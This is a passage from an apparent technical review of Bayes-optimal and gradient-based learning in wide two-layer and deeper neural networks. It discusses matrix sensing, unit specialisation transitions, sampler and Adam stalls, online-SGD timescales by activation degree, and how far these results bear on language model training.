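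The label is also linear in S. This turns the task into a linear regression with d(d+1)/2 unknowns, in which the learner knows in advance what kind of matrix S is. Without noise, the Bayes-optimal error falls continuously and reaches zero at

n = Kd − K²/2 for K up to d, and n = d²/2 for larger K.

These are the numbers of unknowns left after accounting for the rotations. A teacher with K < d has Kd weights, but about K²/2 independent rotations leave S unchanged, so when K = d/2, three examples for every four weights are enough.

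If K is a small fraction of d, the learner's error stays at its starting value until it has half an example per weight. Between half an example and one example per weight, the error is 4x(1 − x) times the starting value, where x = n/(Kd) is the number of examples per weight. Maillard and colleagues obtained the same curve from the theory of narrow networks by taking d to infinity first and then K.

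A fast version of approximate message passing reaches the optimal error. In each round, it combines the evidence from all the examples into a noisy estimate of S, then keeps the estimate's eigenvectors and corrects its eigenvalues for the noise. The equations that describe the algorithm had only one solution in every case Maillard and colleagues examined, so it does not stop at a higher error.

In the noiseless experiments, gradient descent from random weights had about twice the optimal error. Averaging the outputs of networks trained from different starting weights brought the error close to the optimum. Gradient descent behaved as if it drew one network at random from the posterior, though nobody has proved that it samples this way. Such a network and the teacher differ from the posterior average by the same amount on average, and the two differences are uncorrelated, so the network's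 squared error is twice that of the posterior average.

The formula for the optimal error, by contrast, is now a theorem. Maillard and colleagues derived it with the replica method and sketched a proof. In *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing*, Xu, Maillard and colleagues (2025) proved it in full by a different method, for noisy labels and any ratio K/d except 1. Their proof first uses a form of Gaussian equivalence to replace the matrix xxᵀ − I with a Gaussian matrix of the same covariance. The replacement works because S has many eigenvalues of comparable size, unlike the single-direction targets in Wen and colleagues' counterexample.

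### What replaces the table of overlaps

If the activation has parts of degree three or more, a rotation that mixes the units changes the function, so with enough data the student can identify individual units. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) gave a first, heuristic formula for this case in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*. The same group's *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) improved the formula and allowed units to have different output weights. Their *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) then treated networks with several hidden layers.

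For one hidden layer, the teacher computes (1/√K) Σₖ aₖσ(wₖ\*·x/√d), and the labels are this output plus Gaussian noise. The student is Bayes-optimal and has the same form. The leading-order error is the same whether the student is given the output weights aₖ or learns them, because there are only K of them, compared with Kd incoming weights. The theory therefore covers both a committee machine and a two-layer network with both layers trained.

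The test error depends on the covariance between the student's output and the teacher's. If Ωᵢⱼ is the overlap of student unit i with teacher unit j, this covariance is a sum over degrees ℓ of

μ_ℓ² × (1/K) Σᵢⱼ aᵢaⱼΩᵢⱼ^ℓ.

Suppose the student has not specialised and all the output weights are 1, so that there are K² overlaps of order 1/√d. Their squares add up to about K²/d, which after division by K leaves K/d, a finite number. Their cubes contribute at most about K/d^1.5, which vanishes as d grows. In the cubic and higher parts, only large overlaps between matched units can matter. The student learns the linear part completely, since n is far larger than d. Barbier and colleagues therefore need just two quantities:

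- R₂, a single number that measures how well the student's matrix Σₖ aₖwₖwₖᵀ matches the teacher's
- Q(a), the average overlap between a student unit and its own teacher unit, among units with output weight a

If the output weights have mean 0 and average square 1, the test error, apart from the noise in the labels, is

μ₂²(1 − R₂) + Σ_ℓ≥3 μ_ℓ²(1 − E[a²Q(a)^ℓ]).

To find R₂ and Q, the theory couples the matrix problem from the quadratic network to a set of one-weight problems like those for the committee machine.

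Until n/d² reaches a critical value, Q is zero and the student learns only a quadratic approximation of the teacher. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase, because the error is the same whether the teacher's incoming weights are Gaussian or ±1. For the ReLU, the error in this phase cannot fall below the combined variance of the parts of degree three and higher, which is 1/4 − 3/(4π), or about 0.011. This is 3.3% of the ReLU's variance, the same as with random features. The activation tanh(2z) has no quadratic part, so its error stays at about 16% of the variance throughout this phase.

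### Which units and layers specialise first

Beyond the critical value, student units begin to align with individual teacher units. They align first with the teacher units that have the largest output weights, because these affect the labels most. If all the output weights are equal, almost all the units specialise at the same time and the error drops suddenly. If the output weights take the values ±1/√5 and ±3/√5, there are two transitions. For tanh(2z) with K = d/2, the second transition, in which the units with smaller weights specialise, occurs at n/d² ≈ 5 and lowers the error less than the first. Gaussian output weights produce a continuous sequence of transitions.

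With two hidden layers, the first layer specialises before the second. A first-layer unit affects the output through all the second-layer units, and the sum of these effects acts as its output weight. These sums differ between units even when the true output weights are all equal, so some first-layer units are easier to learn. With tanh(2z) activation, Gaussian output weights and both hidden layers half as wide as the input, the second layer starts to specialise at about n/d² = 2.8. The student can also learn part of the product of the two weight matrices before it learns either matrix, much as it learns S without learning the weights.

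For three or more hidden layers, the calculation covers only activations with no constant, linear or quadratic part, which excludes all the standard ones. For these activations, all layers specialise at the same value of n/d², but the overlaps are lower in deeper layers, and deeper teachers require more examples per layer.

These results are physicists' calculations, checked by simulation. Their main assumption is that, on a new input, the outputs of the teacher and of students drawn from the posterior are jointly Gaussian. Simulations with d = 300 supported this, and other researchers have proved a related statement for n proportional to d. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that their formula is exact for one hidden layer when the activation has no quadratic part, and they have a partial proof.

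They are less sure about activations such as the ReLU, where they had to replace the true distribution of the student's matrix with a simpler one that has the same second moment. For purely quadratic units with Gaussian weights, where a rigorous answer is known, their equations sometimes select a specialised solution when K is below about d, even though specialisation is impossible in this case. The free entropy is then off by at most about 1%, and they cannot tell whether the error comes from the theory or the numerical solution.

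They also tried inputs from MNIST, reduced to 12 × 12 pixels, while a random network still supplied the labels. Given the covariance of the images, the theory predicted the error well except when n/d² was small. This supports the theory for realistic inputs, but learning a random network's labels is a very different task from recognising digits.

### A comparison with random features

Barbier and colleagues compared the optimal network with a random-feature model at d = 150 and K = 75, first with ReLU and then with tanh(2z) as the activation. The network had 11,325 weights. The random-feature model had 33,750 features, so it had about three times as many trained parameters. They chose its ridge penalty by cross-validation. Given enough data, the network had a clearly lower test error for both activations.

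Even more random features would not have closed the gap, because only a specialised network can learn the higher-degree parts of the target from about d² examples. The gap should be larger for tanh(2z), which has more of its variance in those parts. (For the ReLU, the paper is inconsistent about whether the optimal network outperforms kernel methods even before it specialises. The result for quadratic units suggests that it does, because a learner that knows the rank of S needs fewer examples.)

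The experimenters drew the network's weights from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that moves through the possible weights and visits each region in proportion to its probability. They started the sampler close to the teacher's weights, which gave the network an advantage beyond the usual ones of a Bayes-optimal learner. The agreement with theory in these runs confirms that a specialised solution exists and has the predicted error, but does not show that a learner could find it without knowing roughly where the teacher's weights are.

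### When training gets stuck

Starting from random weights, the same sampler quickly reached the error of the universal phase and then stopped improving. When the output weights were all equal, or took four values, the time it needed to get below that error grew exponentially with d. When each incoming weight was +1 or −1, a simpler sampler specialised only if it started near the teacher.

Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, got stuck in a similar way. With the ReLU, its error levelled off at twice the best error possible without specialising, as gradient descent's did for quadratic units. With tanh(2z), it levelled off close to the best unspecialised error. Barbier and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of a quadratic part in tanh(2z), which leaves an unspecialised student with only a linear function to fit. Ordinary optimisers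 can match the Bayes-optimal learner at that task.

A larger student can do part of the averaging itself. Averaging the outputs of s networks sampled from the same posterior gives an error of (1 + 1/s) times the optimum, so using five networks reduces the factor from 2 to 1.2. In an experiment with a ReLU teacher of 100 units, a student with 500 units trained by Adam reached about the error that this formula gives for five networks, though it still did not specialise.

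With two hidden layers and equal output weights, the sampler specialised in the first layer but stalled before specialising in the second. Adam did not specialise in either.

The evidence that training gets stuck is weaker for Gaussian output weights, which are used in the comparison with random features. Tests with these weights were inconclusive, and standard algorithms may find the specialised solution, because the strongest units would specialise first and this could make the rest easier to learn. In the other cases, training times grew exponentially in simulations of moderate size, which suggests a real barrier, but nobody has proved that the barrier stops every fast algorithm.

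### Training on fresh examples

Zhou and colleagues study a different way of training the same kind of network, with a new example at every step. Their teacher and student both have K units and output weights fixed at 1, and the labels have no noise. Saad and Solla's equations for the individual overlaps still apply, but there are too many to solve. Zhou and colleagues instead follow the distribution of the overlaps through its moments,

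Q_p = (1/K) Σᵢⱼ Ωᵢⱼ^p.

Early in training, the overlaps in the simulations had a bell-shaped distribution. The first two moments, Q₁ and Q₂, determine this distribution and also measure how well the student has learned the linear and quadratic parts of the target.

The student learns the linear part first. At each step, the gap between the student–teacher value of Q₁ and the teacher's own value shrinks by a fraction 2ημ₁²/d, where η is the learning rate. With the ReLU, η = 0.1 and d = 1,000, this fraction is 1/20,000, so learning the linear part takes a few tens of thousands of examples. The quadratic part takes on the order of d²/η examples, or 10 million. Two equations for Q₂ describe this stage, and simulations matched them closely.

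At the end of this stage, the student's weights are approximately a rotated version of the teacher's, so each student unit is a mixture of many teacher units. The mean squared error levels off at twice the variance of the parts of degree three and higher, which is 0.023 for the ReLU. Half of this error comes from the teacher's higher-degree parts, which the student has not learned, and half from the student's own, which are unrelated to the teacher's.

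Only these higher parts can make the units specialise. Let r be the lowest degree above two that is present in the activation. For the ReLU, one can find r by writing the function as z/2 + |z|/2. The first term is purely linear. The second is even, so it has no cubic part. The coefficient of degree four is proportional to the average of σ(z)(z⁴ − 6z² + 3), which is

(8 − 12 + 3)/√(2π) = −0.40.

This is not zero, so r = 4. For tanh, which has a cubic part, r = 3.

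An overlap ω between one student unit and one teacher unit grows by an amount proportional to ηω^(r−1)/(Kd) per step. Each student unit can specialise on any of K teacher units, so the relevant starting value is its largest initial overlap, which is of order √(log K/K). At a fixed learning rate, ω becomes large after about K^(1+r/2)/(log K)^((r−2)/2) steps. However, the randomness of single examples also shrinks ω, at a rate proportional to η²ω. To keep this shrinkage from exceeding the growth at the start, the learning rate has to fall as (log K/K)^((r−2)/2), which raises the total to about K^r/(log K)^(r−2) steps.

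| Activation | r | Steps at a fixed learning rate | Steps if the rate must shrink |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tanh, ELU | 3 | K^2.5/√(log K) | K³/log K |
| ReLU, GELU | 4 | K³/log K | K⁴/(log K)² |

A single teacher unit whose lowest-degree part has degree r would take about d^(r−1) examples to learn, fewer than the wide network needs by a factor of order K. In the wide network, the student sees only the combined output of K teacher units and has to pick out one of them.

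Zhou and colleagues measured the time of specialisation in networks with K = d up to 560, at a fixed learning rate of 0.1. This time followed the formula for a fixed rate, so the rate did not have to shrink at these sizes. They attribute this to the student relearning the linear and quadratic parts so quickly that it corrects most of the random disturbance to its weights before this can build up. They estimate that the correction shortens specialisation by a factor of about 75 for the ReLU but does not change the power of K in the last column. The experiments therefore support the growth law for ω but do not test the K^r law directly.

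The mathematics becomes less certain with each stage. A scaling argument gives the equation for the linear part. The equations for the quadratic part assume that the overlaps stay Gaussian, and the specialisation time is an estimate based on one representative overlap. Zhou and colleagues have no short list of equations for what happens once specialisation begins.

Specialised students may still fail to copy the teacher. Because r is even for the ReLU, a student unit can align with the reverse of a teacher unit's weight vector as easily as with the vector itself. Fixed output weights cannot correct the sign, and ReLU students remained stuck with a mixture of right and wrong signs. With tanh, some student units temporarily pointed in opposite directions and cancelled each other, but all the student units eventually matched their teacher units.

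For a ReLU network, single-pass training thus needs on the order of d³ to d⁴ examples to specialise, up to logarithmic factors, while the optimal learner needs only a multiple of d². This is consistent with the exponential times that Barbier and colleagues found, because their algorithms had only about d² examples, and more fresh data can remove the need for such a long search.

### Do language models train in this regime?

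Barbier and colleagues argue that their regime is relevant to large language models, because training uses computation most efficiently when the number of weights and the number of training tokens grow in equal proportion. In a transformer of fixed depth, the number of weights grows roughly as the square of the width, so the number of training tokens does too, as in the theory. Transformers also contain ordinary fully connected layers. Barbier and colleagues claim only that some of their findings may carry over qualitatively.

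The comparison of scaling is sound, but it does not show that language models are, as the paper puts it, "near interpolation", because a fixed ratio of data to weights can be large or small. By the storage estimates discussed earlier, large language models train on far more text than they could memorise. Tokens are also not independent examples.

A more serious difference is that in the theory, the teacher that defines the target grows with the student, so doubling the network's width quadruples the number of unknown weights in the task. A language model's target is human language, which does not become more complicated when a company trains a larger model.

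Barbier and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn features, but the two theories, taken literally, would also predict that these models learn very little. Most of their training text appears only once or twice, and in Zhou and colleagues' model, a single pass through a number of examples proportional to d² is enough to learn the quadratic part of the target but not to specialise. The most likely reason for the mismatch is that text has structure, which independent Gaussian inputs lack.
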